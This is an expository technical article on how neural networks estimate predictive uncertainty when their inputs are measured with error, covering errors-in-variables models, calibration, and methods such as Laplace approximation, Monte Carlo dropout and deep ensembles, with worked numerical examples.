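# Predictive uncertainty in deep neural networks with noisy inputs

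## What a network predicts and what its uncertainty means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Scientists and engineers use such networks to estimate one quantity from measurements of others. Many networks also give a spread, called the predictive uncertainty, to show how far off the estimate may be. Most of the usual ways of computing this spread assume that the measured inputs are exact. Measurements from thermometers, laboratory assays, surveys and sensors all contain errors, so the spread may leave out some of the possible error in the estimate. Machine learning research on uncertainty and the much older statistics of measurement error are both relevant to this problem.

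### Networks and predictive distributions

The fully connected feedforward network, a chain of layers, is the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with ReLU computes max(0, Wh + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. "Fully connected" means that every sum uses every number from the previous layer, and "feedforward" means that numbers travel only from input to output. The nonlinear function is needed because a chain of layers without it is equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums plus constants. The graph of a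 ReLU network's function consists of many flat pieces joined together, and the slope of each piece determines how strongly an error in the input changes the output.

Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, trained a network of this type to predict a quality score for Portuguese red wine from 11 chemical properties. The network has three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, where a unit is one weighted sum with its nonlinear step. Martin and Elster fitted its roughly 27,600 weights and constants to 80% of a collection of 1,599 wines. Predicting a number in this way is called regression. In classification, the network chooses among categories, and its last layer gives each category a probability.

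Those probabilities already form a predictive distribution, which describes how likely each possible outcome is. In regression, the predictive distribution is usually a bell curve. The network predicts its centre, and either the network or the training procedure determines its width.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide the spread of a predictive distribution into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is about the model, and it shrinks as training data grow. With 27,600 parameters and fewer than 1,300 training wines, many settings of the network fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for new wines.

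A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the two. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a review for physicists, write it as

variance of y = average over θ of (variance of y given θ) + variance over θ of (mean of y given θ),

where y is the outcome and θ stands for the network's weights and constants. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose two equally plausible settings of a wine network predict scores of 5.2 and 5.8, each with a variance of 0.4 around its own prediction. The aleatoric part is 0.4. The predictions lie 0.3 on either side of their mean, so the epistemic part is 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.49, a standard deviation of 0.7. In practice people obtain such rival settings by training several networks (a deep ensemble) or by switching units off at random (Monte Carlo dropout).

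Much later work cites Hüllermeier and Waegeman's (2019) survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for the two terms in its title. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen, Trollope and colleagues (2024) argue that two terms are too few because researchers need at least four concepts: how uncertain a prediction is, how much of that uncertainty new data would remove, how accurate the prediction is, and how widely the data scatter. A model computes its uncertainty from its own assumptions, so that uncertainty may not match the model's accuracy or the real scatter. "Aleatoric" has been used for the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data and the average spread of the current model's predictions, which are the same only in special cases.

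"Epistemic uncertainty" also has conflicting definitions with serious defenders. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that estimates the probability of an event and has only two candidate answers left after training: the event never happens, or it always does. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of remaining candidates.

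Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by arguing that it always depended on a stated set-up. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) largely accept this defence, provided that researchers name the resource that is supposed to reduce the uncertainty. Their experiments show why this condition matters. On a two-category problem whose true probabilities they knew, a network with few training examples was overconfident, and more data correctly made it more uncertain. Networks only one or two units wide stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 examples. Adding units removed this excess, which would usually be attributed to noise in the data.

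*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric cannot be removed by any amount of data from the conditions of use, but can be removed by a single observation of a different kind. The uncertainty caused by input noise is much like this. Testing a thousand more wines with the same assay will not determine the acidity of a particular bottle, but one reading of that bottle from a far better assay nearly would. Martin and Elster class this uncertainty as aleatoric, which is fair as long as "aleatoric" is defined as irreducible by more data of the same kind.

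### Inputs measured with error

Martin and Elster write the situation as two equations:

x = ζ + u  
y = f(ζ) + e

The true input ζ (zeta) is the exact, unobserved value. The observed input x is ζ plus input noise u. The function f is the real relationship between input and outcome, and the label y is the outcome recorded in a training example, equal to f(ζ) plus label noise e. Both kinds of noise average zero, and Martin and Elster assume both are bell-shaped. An errors-in-variables model accounts for the input noise, while a plug-in model ignores it and treats x as if it were ζ.

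In classical error, an instrument's readings scatter around the true value, so x = ζ + u, with u independent of ζ. In Berkson error, the recorded value is fixed and the true value scatters around it, so ζ = x + u, with u independent of x. A thermostat set to 25 degrees produces Berkson error if the room's temperature varies around that setting. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, which concerns studies of environmental hazards, gives the example of researchers who assign a group's average exposure to each of its members. One dataset can contain both kinds of error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes an analysis of radon exposure by Reeves and colleagues in which some people had individual, imperfect measurements and the rest were assigned the average for their area.

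The difference shows up as soon as someone asks what a reading implies. Suppose the true temperatures of many rooms vary around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and a thermometer errs with a standard deviation of 1. Rooms at 24 degrees are commoner than rooms at 26, so a reading of 25 is more often an overestimate than an underestimate. With bell-shaped distributions the average true temperature behind that reading is

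20 + 5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 24 degrees,

where 4 is the variance of the rooms and 1 that of the thermometer. If 25 is instead a thermostat setting with Berkson error, the average true temperature is simply 25. The pull towards the middle in the classical case produces attenuation, the flattening of a learned relationship. Pure Berkson error leaves the slope of a simple straight-line fit unbiased.

Both kinds are random. The two equations assume that the noise averages to zero, so they leave out systematic errors, such as that of a thermometer that always reads half a degree high.

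### What the interval is for

People usually turn a predictive distribution into an interval, such as a range that should contain the answer 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the value it is meant to contain. This definition is easy to misapply when inputs are noisy, because that value can be any of three things.

Consider a network that predicts a machine's output from a thermometer reading. The output rises by 2 units per degree, and the network has learned this relationship exactly. The thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the output meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If true temperatures vary so widely that the reading is the best estimate of the true temperature, the true output scatters around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit. The meter's error raises the standard deviation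 of the recorded output around the prediction to √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 units.

| Quantity wanted | Question | Correct 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The next label, y | What will the meter show? | prediction ± 2.77 |
| The value at the true input, f(ζ) | What is the machine really producing? | prediction ± 1.96 |
| The function f | What would it produce at exactly 25 degrees? | prediction ± 0 |

Each interval has at least 95% coverage for the quantity it is meant to cover and the wrong coverage for the others. The ± 1.96 interval would contain only about 83% of the meter's readings. The ± 2.77 interval would contain the real output in more than 99% of cases, so it is wider than necessary for 95% coverage. The zero-width interval is correct for the function but would almost never contain the real output behind a thermometer reading.

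With enough data, a plug-in network that reports only its epistemic uncertainty will give ever narrower intervals. This is dangerous when a user wants f(ζ), the value at the true input ζ, because the user will take the intervals at face value even though they omit the uncertainty that comes from seeing the noisy input x instead of ζ. Adding the label noise does not solve this in principle, since Martin and Elster point out that it belongs in the interval only when the user wants to predict the noisy label. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish inference uncertainty, about a model's parameters or functions, from predictive uncertainty, about future observations. The value at the true input fits awkwardly under either heading, which may be one reason its uncertainty is left out.

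### Scoring a stated uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence in 600 cases and is right in 480 of them, and gives 60% confidence in another 400 and is right in 240. The gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

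A classifier can have a low expected calibration error and still be badly calibrated on some kinds of input. Suppose half the inputs come from a good instrument, on which the classifier is right 95% of the time, and half from a poor one, on which it is right 75% of the time. If it reports 85% confidence on every input, its expected calibration error is zero, although it is overconfident on readings from the poor instrument. Coverage averaged over different kinds of input can hide the same problem.

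The negative log-likelihood scores each forecast singly. It is minus the logarithm of the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to what then happened, and lower is better. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s the score is

(y − m)²/(2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²).

The first term penalizes misses, more heavily when s is small, and the second penalizes a large s. For a forecast that misses by 2 units, the score is 2.92 if s is 1, 2.11 if s is 2 and 2.43 if s is 4, so the lowest and best score comes when s equals the miss. Alamri and colleagues list this score among the strictly proper losses, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true distribution.

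The true distribution here is that of the label. On real data, these scores compare a forecast with recorded outcomes, because only those are available. Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on predictive uncertainty partly because one can check it against new observations. In the machine example, a network with the ± 2.77 interval would look perfect by this test, whatever its user wanted to know. Checking an interval for f(ζ) requires knowing both f and ζ. Martin and Elster could do this for data they had generated, but they had no true values for the wines.

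## Why standard training treats the inputs as exact

Researchers usually train a regression network by adjusting its weights and biases to minimize the mean squared difference between its predictions and the recorded labels. The squared difference follows from a short probability argument about the observed input x and the label y, which does not include the true input ζ. Under certain conditions, this argument is valid for predicting labels even when the inputs are noisy, and many people who know their instruments are imperfect rely on it.

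### From probability to squared error

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, gives the derivation in full. A training set is a sample of pairs (x, y), and the most complete description of their source is the joint probability density p(x, y), which gives how common each combination of input and label is. Any joint density splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y given x) × p(x).

The factor p(x) describes which inputs turn up, and p(y given x) describes how the labels scatter at a particular input. If the pairs are independent, the probability density of the whole training set is the product of these terms over all pairs. Minus the logarithm of that product is a sum:

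−Σ ln p(y given x) − Σ ln p(x).

Training searches for the weights that make this sum smallest. The network models only p(y given x), so changing its weights cannot change p(x). The second sum is therefore constant, and Bishop drops it.

To turn what is left into a formula, one has to choose a shape for p(y given x). The standard choice is a bell curve whose centre is the network's output, g(x), and whose standard deviation s is the same for every input. Each pair then contributes the negative log-likelihood from the previous section:

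(y − g(x))²/(2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²).

When s is constant, only (y − g(x))² depends on the weights, and dividing it by 2s² does not change which weights are best, so training minimizes the sum of squared errors. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) likewise equates minimizing the mean squared error with maximum likelihood under Gaussian label noise of constant variance. After training, the best value of s² is the average squared error that remains. The network therefore predicts a separate centre for each input but has one spread for all of them.

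Squared error can also be justified without assuming a bell curve. Suppose five wines have identical readings and quality scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8. Predicting the mean score, 6, gives squared errors that add up to 6, and any other prediction gives a larger total (5.5 gives 7.25). Bishop proves more generally that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, g(x) becomes the average of the labels that occur with x, whatever the shape of their scatter. The remaining error is the average variance of the labels around g(x).

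### Where the input noise goes

Dropping p(x) is valid even when the inputs are noisy, because p(x) still does not depend on the weights. Standard training loses the input noise when it models p(y given x) as a bell curve around g(x). If x = ζ + u and the label depends on ζ, then p(y given x) is an average of p(y given ζ) over all the true inputs that could have produced the reading x. The bell curve replaces this average, so the loss depends on the reading, the label and the spread of the labels, but not on the variance of u.

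A standard network does not represent measurement error in its inputs. A unit in the first layer computes something like w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If the two readings have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂, the sum has variance w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂. This would be easy to calculate from v₁ and v₂, but the network receives only x₁ and x₂. It therefore processes a temperature of 25.0 in the same way whether the reading came from a laboratory probe or a cheap wall thermometer.

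Standard training can therefore account for input noise only as scatter in the labels. In the earlier example, true room temperatures vary around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each room also has a machine whose output is twice the true temperature, measured by a meter with an error variance of 1. Given a thermometer reading, the true temperature has a variance of 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Doubling the temperature multiplies this variance by 4, so the recorded output has a variance of 3.2 + 1 = 4.2 around the best prediction. Because of attenuation, that prediction rises by only 1.6 units per degree of reading. Now suppose instead that the thermometer is exact, the room temperatures have a variance of 5, the machines' output follows that same prediction line, and the meter has an error variance of 4.2. If every distribution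 is bell-shaped, both cases produce pairs (x, y) with exactly the same distribution, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of training data.

Statisticians have long known that even for a straight line with Gaussian noise in both input and label, the data do not in general determine the line if both noise variances are unknown (Jiang and Ma, 2024, *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*). Knowing one of the variances is enough, and so is a second reading of each input, because the differences between repeated readings show how noisy they are. An ordinary training set has one reading per input and no record of its precision.

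This makes some standard wording misleading. *DL101* attributes the error of the best possible predictor to inherent noise or randomness in the data, yet in the first of the two worlds more than three quarters of that error comes from the thermometer and would vanish with a better one. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) are more careful and count noise in the inputs as well as the labels as data uncertainty. But their formula for data uncertainty, like nearly everyone's, adds the noise to the output.

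Training still treats the inputs as exact when the network describes the output more flexibly. Bishop's mixture density network replaces the single bell curve with a weighted sum of several, so the labels at a given x can scatter in any pattern. He drops p(x) there too, for the same reason, and every curve is still conditional on the measured x.

### How the habit took hold

Ting (2026), an astronomer, calls the neglect of input noise "largely a design choice rather than an oversight" in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*. He argues that neural network modelling developed in computer vision and language processing, where input noise is negligible, so its standard architectures have few ways to handle it. A word in a sentence has no measurement error, and a photograph of a cat still clearly shows a cat if a few pixels are wrong. In spectra of faint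 stars, however, the noise in a pixel can be as large as the variation that carries the information.

The explanation accounts better for why the habit persists than for how it began. The vision and language papers that Ting cites date from 2014 and later, but Bishop's derivation is twenty years older and also omits input noise. The habit more likely comes from ordinary least-squares regression, which Bishop presents as the conventional technique and which researchers adopted for neural networks along with its assumptions. Input noise can also be significant in vision. Valdenegro-Toro writes that people in many fields ignore measurement noise because it is usually small, but he makes an exception for computer vision and autonomous driving in crowded, complex surroundings. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and its error usually grows in proportion to the distance, so measurements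 of distant objects are the noisiest.

Researchers generally assumed that inputs contained no noise, even in Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty by assigning probabilities to many possible settings of the weights instead of choosing a single best one. Wright objected early, calling this "clearly an unsafe assumption" for real problems in *Neural network regression with input uncertainty* (1998), and treated the true input as another unknown. The journal version, *Bayesian approach to neural-network modeling with input uncertainty* (1999), repeats the warning.

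Statisticians had methods for noisy inputs but mostly used them to get unbiased coefficients, such as the true effect of a nutrient on blood pressure. Jiang and Ma write that the measurement-error literature has largely avoided prediction because knowing exactly how the label and the reading each depend on the true input is not enough. Prediction also requires the distribution of the true inputs, to work out which of them probably lies behind a given reading. Another reason for the neglect was an influential argument that the problem mostly did not need solving.

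### A reading is an exact measurement of itself

In *Challenges for Predictive Modeling with Neural Network Techniques*, a study of dietary data, Spicker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) trace the argument for treating inputs as exact to a textbook by Raymond Carroll and co-authors. The observed input is a noisy measurement of the true input, but it is an error-free measurement of itself. If only a person's reported sodium intake will be available for predicting their blood pressure, the model may as well relate blood pressure directly to reported intake. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall conclude in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that it is rarely necessary to deal with the error if future readings have the same kind of error as the training readings.

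Treating the inputs as exact is convenient, and it also suits prediction. Squared-error training aims for the average label at each reading, which has the smallest expected squared error of any function of the reading. In the example above, a reading of 25 degrees comes on average from a room at 24, whose machine produces 48 units. A network trained on the readings learns a slope of 1.6 and predicts 40 + 1.6 × 5 = 48. Someone who had corrected for attenuation and recovered the true relationship of two units per degree would predict 50 from the same reading, which is 2 units too high on average. The flattened slope is therefore the right one for forecasting from this thermometer, although it misdescribes how the machine works.

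Kukush and Senko (2020), in *Prediction in polynomial errors-in-variables models*, prove that this holds more generally. They fit straight-line and polynomial relationships to noisy readings by ordinary least squares, assuming that the true inputs and the input noise are Gaussian. The fitted coefficients stay wrong however much data there is, but the predictions converge to the best possible ones. The paper concludes that correct estimates of the coefficients "are useless in the prediction problem" as long as the noise stays the same. For straight lines with Gaussian label noise as well, intervals built from the residuals also approach their stated coverage of new labels as the amount of data grows.

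Jiang and Ma accept that the direct approach is valid, but object that it wastes knowledge. A scientist may know the form of the relationship between the label and the true input from physics or physiology, and a model that relates the label to the reading from scratch does not use this knowledge. In their numerical experiments, using the known relationship improved prediction substantially. Their method needs a guess at the distribution of the true inputs, but its intervals still converge to the right coverage if the guess is wrong. Their objection is weaker when the form of the relationship is unknown, which is often why people choose a neural network.

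The predictions may still be poor, even though they are the best possible from one reading. In the example, their variance is 4.2, compared with 1 for an exact thermometer. More training data cannot lower this variance, but more readings of each room can. According to a formula derived by Spicker and colleagues, averaging four readings of each room, in both training and use, reduces the variance of the true temperature given the readings from 0.8 to 0.24, and the variance of the recorded output to about 1.9.

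### What the defence requires

The label's relationship to the reading can differ in form from its relationship to the true input, so the model must be flexible enough to fit the former. Suppose a machine switches off at exactly 30 degrees. If the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 and true temperatures vary widely, a reading of 29 still leaves a 16% chance that the machine is off, and a reading of 31 leaves a 16% chance that it is on. The probability that the machine is off therefore follows a smooth curve in the reading, even though it is a sharp step in the true temperature. Kukush and Senko warn that, except for straight lines and polynomials, fitting the formula for the true input to the noisy readings generally fails. Neural networks have an advantage because they can approximate almost any curve with enough units, and Spicker and colleagues consider them a natural choice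 for that reason.

The spread has to be flexible too, though people discuss this much less. Suppose the output is the square of the room's distance from 20 degrees, again with a meter variance of 1. Kukush and Senko's formula for a quadratic relationship gives the recorded output a standard deviation of 1.5 at a reading of 20, where the curve is flat, and 7.3 at a reading of 25, where it is steep, even though the thermometer is equally accurate at both. A network trained on squared error can learn the right centre at both readings, but its single s will be too large at 20 and too small at 25.

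Input noise raises the lowest error that any model can reach on new cases, but a large network can still fit its training labels almost perfectly, including their noise. Spicker and colleagues conclude that noisy inputs widen the gap between training error and error on new cases. Setting s² to the average squared error on the training data, as Bishop's formula prescribes, then understates the uncertainty. Calculating s² from cases that the network did not train on avoids this.

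The noise must also be transportable, meaning that the readings in use have errors from the same distribution as the readings in training. Medicine has many examples where this fails. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) give the example of blood pressure in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. Research studies often average several readings taken under standard conditions, while a clinic may have neither the time nor the same device. They simulated models that estimate a patient's risk from such measurements. When the error was the same in development and in use, the estimated risks stayed calibrated, even if the error was large. When the readings in use were noisier than those in development, the risks were too extreme. When they were more precise, the risks were not extreme enough, so switching to a better instrument can spoil the calibration of a model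 trained on a worse one.

Even if the noise stays the same in a new setting, the network's predictions can be wrong, because the best guess at the true input also depends on the population. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall explicitly assume that future true inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. If the same thermometer and type of machine are used in a building whose rooms average 26 degrees, a reading of 25 comes on average from a room at 25.2 degrees. The expected output is then 50.4, but the network still predicts 48. A model of the true relationship f would still hold in the new building, although interpreting a reading would require the new average. This is the strongest practical reason to learn f even when the aim is prediction.

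Finally, the defence holds only if the goal is to predict the label, which is the recorded output. It fails for someone who asks what the machine would produce at exactly 25 degrees, because the true answer is 50 and the network's answer approaches 48 as the data grow. If the errors of the thermometer and the meter are independent, the best single guess for f(ζ), the true output behind a particular reading, is the same as for the recorded output, as Kukush and Senko note. Only the interval is wrong, because it includes the meter's error, and a user can subtract that error's variance only by knowing it from another source.

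The network's prediction for the machine is also wrong if the thermometer's and meter's errors are correlated. Suppose the two instruments share a power supply whose fluctuations push both readings up or down together, giving their errors a covariance of 0.5. A thermometer reading of 25 then partly predicts the meter's error. The network's forecast rises to 48.5, which is right for the meter but half a unit too high for the machine. Kukush and Senko give the correction, which requires knowing the covariance.

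### When some readings are noisier than others

Real datasets often combine measurements from different instruments. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall consider data from several laboratories, with future measurements coming from yet another. Suppose half the rooms have a nearly exact thermometer and half have a poor one with an error of 2 degrees, and the network is given the reading but not the type of thermometer. A reading of 25 from a good thermometer means the room is at 25 degrees and the output should be 50. The same reading from a poor one means the room is at 22.5 degrees on average and the output should be 45. High readings come more often from the poor thermometers, so a perfectly trained network outputs about 46 for both.

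The predicted spread has the same problem. The recorded output should have a standard deviation of about 1 when the reading comes from the good thermometer and 3 when it comes from the poor one. A network that has learned the correct spread at every reading predicts 3.4 in both cases, because its input doesn't identify the thermometer and the spread has to cover both possibilities. Its intervals can have perfect coverage over the whole mixture of readings, but for the owner of the good thermometer they are more than three times too wide and centred almost 4 units too low.

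Treating a noisy reading as exact can be defended on the grounds that the reading is an error-free measurement of itself. The same is true of the reading together with its noise level, so one can give the network both. Valdenegro-Toro describes using measurement noise as an extra input in this way and expects the output uncertainty to grow with the noise. The method works if the training data cover the noise levels that occur in use and somebody has recorded those levels.

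If the noise in future readings differs from the noise in much of the training data, ordinary regression on the pooled readings no longer estimates the average outcome for a given future reading. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall construct an estimator that reweights the training readings according to their error distributions and that of the future reading. When enough of the training data have the same error as the future readings, and the error distributions are hard to estimate, they recommend simply discarding the rest. Both approaches require information about the error in the future readings. Without a way to estimate that error distribution, such as repeated measurements, the best prediction is not identifiable, meaning that no method can recover it from the data.

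## How networks estimate uncertainty and what each method leaves out

A regression network trained on squared error has one spread for all its predictions. Since the early 1990s, researchers have devised several ways to give each prediction its own spread and to include uncertainty about the weights. The methods differ in which parts of the variance they count and in how much computing they need, but the standard version of each treats the observed input as exact. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, point out that this was true of the first attempts, in 1992 and 1994. As with squared error, input noise can affect the estimated spread only by adding scatter to the labels, which some of the methods measure.

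### A second output for the spread

In the mid-1990s Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave the network a second output. The first output is the usual prediction μ(x). The second is a variance σ²(x), which passes through an exponential function to keep it positive. Training still minimizes the negative log-likelihood, but σ² now depends on the input and has to stay in the formula:

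(y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x).

The best value of σ²(x) at a given reading is the average squared error at that reading. The second output therefore learns how far the labels scatter around the prediction, whatever the cause. In the earlier example of a room thermometer and a machine whose output is twice the true temperature, the learned variance approaches the total of 4.2, of which the thermometer contributes 3.2.

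Dividing by σ²(x) also makes training concentrate on the readings whose labels scatter little. This helps once σ²(x) is roughly right, but early in training it does harm, because any reading the network fits badly is assigned a large σ²(x), gets little weight and stays badly fitted. Nix and Weigend avoided this by training in three phases. They first fitted μ(x) alone on half of the data, then froze it and fitted σ²(x) to the squared errors on the other half, and finally trained both together on a new split. The second phase needs fresh data because errors on the training examples understate the noise.

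Nix and Weigend tested learned variances on artificial data with known noise that varied with the input, using 1,000 training examples and 100,000 new ones. Of the new labels, 67.0% fell within one learned standard deviation and 94.6% within two. The corresponding figures for the true standard deviations were 68.4% and 95.4%. On measurements of a laser's intensity, where the only known noise was rounding, two learned standard deviations contained 94.9% of the training labels but 88.0% of the new ones. The learned variance there came largely from the network's imperfect approximation of the laser, and Nix and Weigend describe it as the sum of noise and misspecification.

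The extra variance output takes almost no computation, but it can make the predictions worse. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a standard dataset of concrete strength, and adding a variance output raised the typical error from 5.28 to 5.69. The method also leaves out epistemic uncertainty, because it uses a single setting of the weights. Far from the training data, the network extrapolates σ²(x) as it does any other output.

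### Probabilities over the weights

Bayesian methods estimate the epistemic part of predictive uncertainty. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training, and update it with the training data to get a posterior, which gives high probability to weights that fit the data well. The spread of the predictions across the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so every practical method approximates it.

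The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it hardly changes. The matrix A of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, records this steepness. If g(x) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, the variance of a prediction is

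g(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ g(x) + σ²,

where the first term is epistemic and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The simplest case is a model with one weight that predicts the same number for every input. Then g is 1 and, with no prior, A is N/σ² for N training examples. The first term becomes σ²/N, the textbook variance of an average.

*On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) shows that the first term, averaged over the training inputs, equals σ² × γ/N, where γ is the effective number of weights and N is the number of training examples. Where the data are dense, the term is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training examples nearby and much smaller than the noise term. The paper also identifies a weakness in assuming constant σ², because a single isolated training example is then enough to pull the total variance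 around it below 2σ², making the model confident about a whole region.

The Laplace formula uses g(x), the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. An input error changes the output through the derivative with respect to the input, which the formula does not contain. Input noise affects the Laplace error bar only if the researcher estimates σ² from the scatter of the labels.

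The Hessian is the main computational burden. Martin and Elster's wine network has about 27,600 weights and constants, so its full Hessian has over 760 million entries. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts, which are to factor the matrix into smaller ones or keep only its most important directions. In 2000, Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray found in *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks* that an approximate Hessian built from first derivatives, which takes less computation, gave about the same coverage as the exact one. A more drastic shortcut treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. For the wine network this leaves 51 numbers and a 51-by-51 matrix, but it ignores all uncertainty about the earlier layers. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), Daxberger and colleagues showed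 in 2021 that this version is about as well calibrated as a deep ensemble and adds almost no overhead.

Variational inference instead chooses a simple family of distributions in advance and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. A common choice gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. Training draws weights from the current curves, computes the loss and adjusts the curves to minimize

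−(average over q of Σ ln p(y given x, w)) + KL(q, prior).

Here q is the chosen distribution of the weights w, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from the prior. The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalizes departing from the prior. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of weights from q, computes the mean and variance of the outputs, and adds the label noise to the variance. The true input ζ does not appear in the objective, because p(y given x, w) describes the labels given the reading x.

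According to *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter on testing approximate posteriors, all variational methods understate uncertainty unless the chosen family of distributions includes the true posterior. In one of its experiments, networks filled gaps in a record of the sun's output, and the variational error bars were considerably too small.

### Dropout as a cheap approximation

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference with an unusual family of distributions, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero. Leaving dropout on at prediction time therefore gives draws from an approximate posterior. One runs the same input through the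 network T times, takes the average of the outputs as the prediction and calculates

variance of the T outputs + 1/τ.

The first part is the epistemic spread, and 1/τ is the variance of the label noise. Gal and Ghahramani derive τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l describes how smooth the researcher expects the function to be, N is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The researcher's settings therefore determine the label-noise estimate, which is the same for every input. Halving λ halves the estimated noise variance, even though the data have not changed. To represent the scatter that noisy inputs cause, the researcher has to tune these settings against held-out labels or add Nix and Weigend's second output.

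Dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty has a problem too, because it doesn't directly depend on the amount of training data. Suppose an output of 48 is the sum of 100 equal contributions of 0.48, and dropout switches each one off with 10% probability and scales up the rest to compensate. The standard deviation across passes is then 1.6, and the same weights would give that value whether the network had seen a hundred examples or a million. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) similarly object, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, and that a dropout rate that isn't tuned to the data does not. Some later versions of dropout learn the rate during training.

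### Deep ensembles and the two variance terms

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative:

1. Build a network with a mean output and a variance output, as Nix and Weigend did.
2. Train several copies on the full training set, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order. Five is the recommended number.
3. Combine the copies as equally plausible forecasts.

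A network can reach many good solutions, and training from different starting weights leads to different ones. The bootstrap, an older approach that trains each copy of the network on a random resample of the data, made the results worse because each copy saw only about 63% of the distinct examples.

An optional step also trains each copy on inputs shifted by 1% of their range in the direction that most increases the loss, with the labels unchanged. This makes the forecast smoother around each training example. It is the only step that allows for the possibility that a label came from a slightly different input, but it does not model measurement error, because the shift is the same size for every instrument and its direction is not random.

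If copy m predicts mean μₘ(x) and variance σₘ²(x), the variance of the combined forecast is

average of σₘ²(x) + variance of μₘ(x) across the copies.

This sum is the law of total variance, with the copies representing the plausible settings of the weights. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the same sum for their committees of networks in 2000. The first term is the learned label variance and the second is the epistemic spread. Both are functions of the reading x, and neither contains the variance of the thermometer's error. Training pushes each σₘ²(x) towards the scatter of the labels at reading x. The thermometer's error adds to that scatter, which is the only way input noise can enter the calculation.

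The thermometer example shows how the terms change as the number of training examples, N, grows. The best prediction is a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters. If the copies disagree as much as a Bayesian posterior would, Williams and colleagues' formula gives an average epistemic variance of 4.2 × 2/N. The last column below shows how often the machine's true output falls within 1.96 epistemic standard deviations of the prediction.

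| Training rooms | Epistemic variance | Learned label variance | Part of it from the thermometer | True outputs inside the epistemic interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.084 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.0084 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.00084 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5% |

Reporting only the disagreement between networks therefore works less well as the dataset grows. Adding the learned label variance gives an interval of about ±4, which contains 95% of the recorded outputs and about 97.5% of the true ones.

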